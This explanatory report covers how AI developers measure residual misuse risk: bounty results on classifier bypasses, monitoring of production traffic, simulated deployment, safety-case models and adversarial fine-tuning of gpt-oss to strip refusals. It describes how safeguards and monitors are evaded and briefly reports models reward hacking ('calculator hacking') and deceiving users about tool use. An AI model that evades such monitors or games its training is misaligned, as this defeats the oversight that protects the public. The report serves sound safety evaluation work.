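| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The system in the first row has the same design as the 2025 prototype, but Anthropic had set it to refuse far fewer requests. Four attacks got it to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Nobody had managed this against the prototype. Part of the prototype's strength may well have come from refusing so many requests, though the comparison is imperfect because the questions and the underlying models differed.

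The probe in the last row is a simple calculation on signals that the model already produces as it writes, so it takes almost no extra computation. It screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier in the second row. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one high-risk bypass and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions.

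One bypass in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, which includes the rate for the system in the first row. If the two systems had the same true bypass rate, the newer one would have at most one of their 14 combined bypasses about 15% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the true uncertainty is larger.

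The skill of the attackers may matter more than the number of attempts. Bounty participants found no attack that got the third system to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal bypasses, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. So even if bounty participants find no universal bypass, a more skilled or better-equipped team might.

The result also depends on how a universal bypass is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define it as an attack that works consistently on most questions in a domain, but their main claim about the newest system concerns attacks that get answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk bypass got answers to at least six, so it arguably counts as universal under their definition.

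### What ordinary traffic shows

Production traffic is well suited to measuring wrongly blocked requests, because nearly all of it is legitimate. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 study came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 percentage points. The 0.05% figure for the newest system came from a month of shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without affecting what users receive. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

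The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrongly refused requests about chemistry than in general traffic, so a safeguard that most people never encounter may still disrupt chemists' work daily.

A safeguard's flag rate, the share of traffic that it flags, provides almost no information about its recall. If ten of a million requests are dangerous, a classifier that flags nine of them and 491 harmless requests has a flag rate of 0.0500%. A classifier that flags the same 491 harmless requests but misses all ten dangerous ones has a flag rate of 0.0491%. The rates are almost the same, even though the first classifier catches 90% of the dangerous requests and the second catches none.

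Enforcement figures, such as the number of accounts a company bans or the time it takes to close a bypass, show whether the company acts on what it detects. They are an ambiguous measure of danger, because more bans may mean that misuse has increased or that the monitor has improved, and fewer may mean that attackers have learned to avoid detection.

Even recall can mislead when averaged over traffic. Suppose a safeguard blocks 990 of 1,000 ordinary misuse attempts and 2 of 10 skilled ones. Its recall across all attempts is 992 out of 1,010, or 98.2%, but its recall against skilled attackers is 20%. Usage-weighted and worst-case aggregation over configurations differ in the same way.

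Which figure matters more depends on the threat. If only skilled attackers could turn the model's help into serious harm, the company should judge the safeguard by the 20%. If the threshold concerns novices, the ten ordinary attempts that got through also matter, and so do the skilled ones if the attackers publish their method for novices to copy.

The 20% is also very uncertain because it comes from ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. Collecting more traffic would reduce this uncertainty slowly because skilled attempts are so rare in it, whereas red-teamers can make as many as the company will pay for.

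### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers examine a million randomly chosen requests and find none in which the model gave seriously dangerous help. If the model gives such help with probability p on each request, the chance of finding no cases in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per million, but that rate would still allow up to about 3,000 cases in a billion requests.

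To lower the limit to one case per billion, they would need to examine three billion requests without finding any. At this scale, random samples can realistically show only that a failure is uncommon, not that it will never happen. Partly for this reason, companies run classifiers that need little compute on all their traffic instead of relying on samples.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every case they see. If they recognise only 20%, the limit rises fivefold, to 15 per million, or 15,000 in a billion. Companies usually don't know this percentage, because real requests aren't labelled as dangerous or harmless. Experts can read only a small number of them, and an automated grader may miss the same skilled attempts that the safeguard missed.

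Developers can estimate how much misuse their monitors miss by having red-teamers send known attacks through the live system and counting how many the monitors catch. They can also compare the cases found by two monitors. If one finds 40 cases of misuse, the other finds 30, and 20 cases appear on both lists, then the second monitor has found half of the first one's cases. If it also finds half of all cases, there are about 60 in total, and the two monitors together have missed about 10.

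The estimate of 60 is too low if both monitors tend to miss the same attempts, which is likely when an attacker has worked to make a request look innocent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. A company would therefore do better to pair monitors of different types, though even these will miss some of the same attempts.

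A clean record can also go out of date quickly, because it reflects only the methods attackers knew when the traffic was sampled. Once someone publishes a new bypass, many people may use it at once. Shadow deployment has a further limitation because the classifier blocks nobody. Attackers therefore have no reason to change their methods, and the results do not show how well the classifier would work once they tried to evade it.

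Finally, some traffic cannot serve as evidence because the company does not store it. The company can still block a dangerous answer as the model writes it, but it cannot go back later to look for the ones it missed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for keeping any logs needed for monitoring and repair, and for documenting how the safeguards would work on other companies' systems. The limit of 3 per million applies only to the traffic from which reviewers drew their sample, and an attacker who knows which services keep fewer records can choose one of them.

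### Testing a new model on old conversations

Production traffic can also inform a decision before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next answer. An automated grader checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

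For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Unusually hard prompts can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it will occur in everyday use.

The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would be more accurate on average, but the data did not support this. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it seems useful mainly for spotting changes.

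The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way for a model to earn credit in training without doing what its developers intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but production traffic contained 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved slightly differently. They estimate that with an exact copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

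These measurements cover a model's own misbehaviour in everyday use, so they do not show how well safeguards stop a determined attacker. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, the coding tool Codex, and requests that customers' software sends directly to the model. They also left out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning an attack has good reason to be in one of these groups. Because the method replaces only one answer in each conversation, it also cannot show how a user would react to a refusal.

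Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at a rate of about 0.003% or more. A behaviour just below that rate could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests, which seems the right role.

Outsiders have difficulty checking this kind of evidence. OpenAI acknowledged in a post on its alignment blog that independent researchers generally cannot see production conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The resulting predictions were weaker but still informative, so an outside group could roughly check a company's claims about everyday behaviour.

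### Forecasting failures that are too rare to sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk of a large deployment from a test that may be too small to contain a single failure. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, they measured the probability of a harmful answer to each request rather than checking a single answer. Requests that look safe on one try often have a small probability of producing a harmful answer, and a few have a much higher probability than the rest.

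The researchers then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one request in n has a probability at or above it. They found that −ln Q(n) falls approximately as a power of n, which is a straight line on log-log axes. They could therefore fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

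In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, of producing a harmful answer. The riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves the exponent, so the forecast probability for the riskiest request is e⁻⁴, about 2%, among 10,000 requests and e⁻², about 14%, among 100,000. Testers who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

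Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful answer or keyword instead of judging complete answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a wider set of comparisons, including tests of only 100 requests, 72% were that close.

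A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a forecast that is too low could give a company false confidence. In the wider comparisons, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the requests. Because the forecasts depend on only the ten riskiest requests in the test, they also vary with which requests are included.

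The method assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and the misuse experiments simulated attackers who do not adapt. Under those conditions, a company can use it to predict that a safeguard with no failures in 1,000 tries is likely to fail at least once in 100,000. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their later requests may be much more dangerous than a random sample of their earlier ones. To estimate that risk, a company still needs red-teamers who adapt in the same way.

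## How do the two standards combine in a decision to deploy?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apply the two standards in sequence. They use the strongest result from capability testing to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, then judge the residual risk to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper that Google cites in its framework, describes this sequence in terms of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer first makes an "inability" safety case, arguing that the model can't do the dangerous task. Once the model can do the task, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will keep attackers from using that ability.

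### Who decides, and on what grounds

If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds from the Capabilities Report that a model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In that report, OpenAI staff describe the ways the severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable gaps in the evidence.

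The group then has three options. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose better ones or a different kind of deployment, such as a release to vetted customers only. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

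The group only advises; the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept residual risk, with or without the group's participation. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and the full board can reverse them, which is the main check on leaders who want to release a product over the group's objections.

OpenAI keeps some worst-case reasoning at this stage. For every plausible known route to severe harm, it wants at least one of three claims about malicious users to hold: that they can't get the help, that monitoring will catch them, or that only trustworthy people have access. Safeguards that cover only nine of ten routes fail, even if few attackers would take the tenth. On each route, however, the safeguards only have to be sufficient, and OpenAI leaves that to judgement.

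Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary protections if it showed that the model was far enough below every capability threshold. Otherwise, the model needed the third level of safeguards and a follow-up capability assessment. The follow-up had to confirm that the model was far enough below the next thresholds, because the third level was too weak for a model that could, for example, substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic therefore needed this second capability test even if the safeguards held up extremely well against test attacks.

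Anthropic also planned for a model that needed safeguards the company didn't have ready. It could use interim measures that gave the same assurance as the required safeguards, such as blocking answers on one subject or passing those questions to a weaker model. If it couldn't, which it expected to be rare, it would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold.

The 2026 rewrite replaced this gate with a broader weighing of risks and benefits. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic now assesses the absolute risk each threat still poses after safeguards, then the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps this procedure. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months rather than with each launch, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.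 The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

Anthropic weighed benefits when it wrote the version 2.2 standard, but now does so when it applies the standard. In principle, a risk that would have failed the old test could therefore pass because the model is useful enough. In return, readers get a published account of the total risk, which a simple pass would not give them.

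Google has the most explicit acceptance rules. Google DeepMind (2025) announced "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of an update to its framework. Under the current version, Google accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its capability levels, reasoning that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to the harm. The decision to accept the risk of these models therefore depends entirely on the capability test.

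If a model reaches a capability level for misuse, Google must judge that safeguards have made the residual risk of an external release acceptable and that it protects the model's weights well enough against theft. For a Critical Capability Level, it also needs a safety case. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. These require a residual risk assessment but not a safety case.

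None of these rules gives a number for acceptable residual risk. Google wants safeguards in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is no more exact. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, supports the general direction of OpenAI's misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A demanding capability test therefore ensures that somebody has to make a deployment decision, but not that the decision will be demanding.

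The same commentary treats misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the company's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably happen before large-scale misuse and the company can withdraw the model when it notices. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since criminals who find a useful tool tend to use it repeatedly, but less convincing for biological weapons, where the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

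A judgement made at release can also come too late, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's framework covers some internal use, requiring safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company if the model is at High in cybersecurity. Google requires a residual risk judgement before high-risk internal use of models that reach its AI research levels, but for misuse it requires one only before external release.

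### Why one standard can't do both jobs

It makes sense to judge a model by its most dangerous configuration and its safeguards by an overall estimate of risk, because neither standard gives sensible results for both.

Under a strict worst-case standard, a safeguarded model is judged by the highest score anyone can get from it, including by bypassing the safeguards. If a universal bypass exists, that score is about the same as the bare model's, so the safeguards make no difference to the result. Expert testers found universal bypasses even in a system that had withstood Anthropic's bounty participants. If one such discovery meant failure, no known safeguard could pass, and every capability threshold would in effect ban deployment of the models that reached it.

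If the capability test and the safeguard assessment both weighted results by how common each kind of use is, nearly every model would pass. Suppose a service handles ten billion requests a year, and 1,000 people each make 100 requests as part of a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe. Their 100,000 requests are 0.001% of the total. Safeguards that failed on all of them but made no other mistakes would still handle 99.999% of requests correctly. The earlier capability test would also have hidden the danger, because few people use the most dangerous configurations.

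The maximum score becomes useful again at the safeguard stage if evaluators account for the attacker's spending. M(B) is the highest score an attacker with budget B can get from a model. Safeguards don't change the model's ability, but evading them adds a cost E, so the attacker can get at most M(B − E). If the best configuration costs $50,000 and a bypass costs another $20,000, an attacker with $60,000 can afford only a weaker configuration. If someone posts the bypass online, E falls almost to zero and the attacker can get the full score.

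Safeguard tests measure how much time and money an attacker needs, as well as whether a bypass exists. OpenAI describes this measure as "success per resources". The chance of detection also matters. Suppose each try has a 0.5% chance of producing a dangerous answer and a 2% chance of getting the account closed. A patient attacker would eventually succeed if accounts were never closed, but the chance of succeeding before the account is closed is only 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20%. Opening five accounts one after another raises that chance to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so companies also test how easily a banned user can return.

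### What a residual risk estimate looks like

An invented example shows how to combine the evidence from both stages. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model for a severe attack. Two per cent get past the safeguards, and monitoring fails to stop half of those in time. For the remaining attempts, the model's help raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The expected number of extra successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

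The one percentage point comes from capability tests and uplift studies, the 2% from attacks on the safeguards, and the one-half from tests of monitoring. The number of attempts is mostly guesswork. Whether one extra attack per decade is acceptable depends on how much harm it would do, and a company that expected thousands of deaths from each attack would have trouble defending that rate.

The estimate changes greatly if attackers share a bypass that always works.

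| Situation | Attempts that get past the safeguards in a year | Extra successful attacks expected |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 2% chance | 20 | 0.1 |
| Attackers share a reliable bypass all year | 1,000 | 5 |
| They share it for one month before the company closes it | About 102 | About 0.5 |
| They share it all year and monitoring stops nobody | 1,000 | 10 |

The last row is the same as having no safeguards. The third row shows the value of fast repair, but it assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year. People who had been waiting for a bypass might all use it in that month.

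The 2% could also mean two very different things. Each attempt might separately have a 2% chance of getting through. Or it might be that nothing gets through in 49 years out of 50, and in the other year somebody publishes a bypass and every attempt succeeds. Both give an average of 20 bypasses and 0.1 extra attacks a year. But in the second case, a company that looked back over five years would have about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of finding no bypasses, and might conclude that its safeguards were nearly perfect.

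Safeguard failures are correlated because users face the same classifiers, so a bypass that one person discovers can work for everyone. Insurers face the same problem with earthquakes, since they can't learn much about the cost of a bad year from a quiet decade. A company can't infer from an average year how much harm a bad year could bring. It has to estimate separately how likely such a bypass is and how fast it could respond.

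Even a 5% chance each year that a reliable bypass circulates all year raises the expected number of extra attacks from 0.1 to about 0.35 (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5). The years with a bypass account for more than 70% of that total. If the company can always close the bypass within a month, the expected number falls to about 0.12.

### A full safety case for misuse safeguards

The fullest attempt to join the two kinds of evidence is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues from AISI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere. It describes how a hypothetical developer could show that an AI assistant doesn't increase the risk of large-scale harm beyond a threshold T. Capability tests have already shown that the assistant is dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it lacks dangerous capabilities. The developer instead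 aims to show that the assistant with safeguards is about as risky as a less capable model without them.

The developer starts with one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need to make. Testers try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). For each tester, this gives a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

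To avoid interrupting the experiment, the developer leaves testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that figure to account for illegal methods the team can't use. The developer combines the testers' curves and extrapolates them to estimate E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

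This time cost feeds into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let p(t) be an attacker's chance of success after working for time t, and let f(t) describe how long attackers are willing to work. With a attempts a year and expected damage D from each success, the annual risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

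To find p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, the developer takes the curve for the unprotected one and delays it. If an attacker makes Q requests per unit of time, r requests take r/Q without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) with them, and the attacker has the same chance of success at both points:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose an attacker makes five requests a day and has a 4% chance of success after 30 days with the unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards for those 150 requests takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches that 4% chance only on day 90. If half of all attackers would work for 30 days but only a tenth would work for 90, a fifth as many get that far, so the safeguards reduce the risk without making any request impossible.

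The developer deploys only if the estimated risk is below T, and keeps testing afterwards. Testers may search the internet for new bypasses and buy them on black markets, as real attackers could. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. Using illustrative figures rather than measurements, they found that the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. They accept that a month would be too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and they leave such threats to future work.

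The simulation handles correlated failure better than an average of past traffic would, because it models what happens once a universal bypass exists. However, it leaves out any effect that news of the bypass would have on how many people attempt an attack, or when. A widely shared bypass could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would shorten the three months.

The uplift model itself rests on six assumptions:

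- Novices need at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative. A developer can assume a generous number of requests per day. The assumption that time is the only factor seems harder to make conservative, because a novice without help may never notice a mistake that an assistant would catch, however long they work.

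Whether attempts are independent matters less for the average than it seems, because expected losses add up in the same way whether attempts fail separately or together, provided that each attempt's chance of success is right. That chance is hard to estimate when all attempts depend on the same safeguards, and when attackers learn from earlier successes.

The equations also wrongly assume that an attacker keeps using the assistant however long evasion takes, when a real attacker would give up and go back to a search engine. With strong enough safeguards, the attacker's estimated chance of success can therefore fall below what it would have been without any assistant, and the calculation counts the difference as a reduction in risk. Unless the developer excludes these negative values, they could cancel out real uplift to other attackers.

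Much of the evidence in the finished safety case consists of expert estimates of the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers will persist and how likely they are to succeed without help. Since the risk is proportional to the number of attempts, a tenfold error in that number makes the risk estimate wrong by a factor of ten, no matter how carefully the testers timed their attacks. Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but prefer it to having no model. They also warn that a developer who makes every estimate conservative may raise false alarms.

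The claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month has even weaker support. The paper's evidence for it is the developer's own policy of doing so. Restricting a product that millions of people pay for is a commercial decision as well as a technical one. An outsider would want to see that the company had done it before or at least rehearsed it, and the paper does recommend drills.

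Even so, the method is better than just stating that risk is acceptably low, because critics can see which number they disagree with. Someone who expects 5,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000 can put in that figure and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### When other companies' models count

All three companies let rivals' models affect the decision to deploy. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so a second model adds little risk. This added risk is the marginal risk, while the absolute risk covers everything people could do with the company's own model.

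Competitors' models mostly affect how a developer judges its safeguards, not whether its model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google measures uplift for misuse against a world without generative AI. A model therefore still reaches the threshold when competitors sell similar models, but the safeguards it then needs can change.

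OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Google lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors in its residual risk assessment, but does not attach those conditions. Google may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it matches what others use for similar models.

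Anthropic requires more explanation and higher-level approval. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small.

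This was a change of position. In 2023 Anthropic had excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. It had also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views, an Anthropic employee expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. The employee also pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

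Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the public less safe. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. A simpler argument is that safeguards block some legitimate requests from chemists and security professionals, and blocking them does little to prevent harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

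But every company can make this argument at once. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, and attackers use them to carry out ten extra attacks a year. If either company withdraws its model, the attackers switch to the other and the figure stays near ten. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of almost zero, even though the two together cause substantial harm. If both added the safeguards from the earlier example, the figure would fall to 0.1.

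OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its standards. If two companies both followed that rule, neither could fall below the other, so they couldn't take turns lowering their standards. The rule gives less protection against a third company that has no standard, because OpenAI could then move down to just above it. The requirement not to increase overall risk doesn't prevent this, since both companies in the two-company example would satisfy it.

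The comparison is also hard to make. A company can attack a rival's product and see how easily its safeguards fail, but it can't see the monitoring that runs afterwards or how quickly the rival closes accounts. Two models with similar benchmark scores may differ in how much they help with a particular attack. The company making the comparison also has a commercial interest in finding its competitor careless.

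Anthropic tries to make competition favor safety with two conditional promises about models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor has caught up, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. The collective action problem is also worst in that case, and Anthropic thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers.

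## What changes when weights or fine-tuning are released?

The residual risk estimates so far assume that the company runs the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and train it further. The company's classifiers and monitoring don't come with the copy, and the company can't stop a misuser by closing their account. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits open weights with benefits, including safety research that is impossible without them, but warns that the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

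In the earlier invented example, safeguards cut the expected number of extra attacks from 10 a year to 0.1. Once the weights are public, that number can stay at 0.1 only if the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points instead of 1. The decision to release therefore depends almost entirely on the capability test.

A mistake in that test also lasts longer when the weights are open. If someone writes a much better scaffold for a model that runs on the company's servers, the company can test again and add safeguards. With open weights, it has to account for future scaffolds before release.

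### What the frameworks allow

In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic warned that its red-teaming tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it released a model's weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access. It reasoned that fine-tuning would probably make safeguards easy to remove. So in practice, Anthropic could have published weights only for models far enough below the thresholds to skip those tests.

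Google leaves itself more discretion. It normally requires the weights of a model that reaches a capability level to be protected against theft, but it can accept the risk without that protection if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights "outweigh the risks". It doesn't explain how it would weigh the benefits against the risks.

This exception covers only the security requirement. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google must still judge that the residual risk of deploying it externally is acceptable. Because users could remove the safeguards, that judgement would have to rest mostly on the other factors Google considers, such as what other public models can do.

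### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates measure only the released version, which an attacker can change.

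OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could do substantial extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is generous compared with the cost of training gpt-oss-120b itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

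The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then used it to train separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology, where the model could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on hacking challenges. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from High capability there and they didn't expect this kind of training to close the gap.

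They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. In biology, they also tested three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above most experts, below their consensus answer |
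| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert |
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Above |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher | Below the top fifth of experts |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly lower | Not compared | No measured baseline |
| Five simulated network attacks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared | No measured baseline |

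SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further biology tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused those tests and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The model usually failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

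OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings supported the release. OpenAI did not have to show that any safeguard would survive, because it had concluded that the model was below the threshold without them.

Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR (2025), which reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published protocols, so the conclusion depended heavily on that test. OpenAI told METR that it had registered internal thresholds for High in biology before testing, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

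METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review the fine-tuning rather than repeat it because the work was resource-intensive. No independent group therefore reproduced the central result as part of that review.

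### Does one budget cover everyone who comes later?

OpenAI used its own training methods, which are better than those of most attackers, on a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The result is probably close to, or even above, the most a single attacker could have achieved in August 2025.

This evidence is less convincing as a limit on what people will do over the following years. If the cost of a given improvement halves every year, work that costs $8 million today will cost $1 million in three years. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and that further training on documents filtered out of the original data might have made the model more capable.

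Attackers can also build on other people's work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, but an attacker who downloads those weights benefits from the start-up's spending for free. An attacker's effective budget therefore includes what other people have spent on weights they published.

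The best reply to the objection that nobody can predict the largest future fine-tuning budget relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models that were already available, such as DeepSeek R1, and better fine-tuning techniques would make those models more dangerous too.

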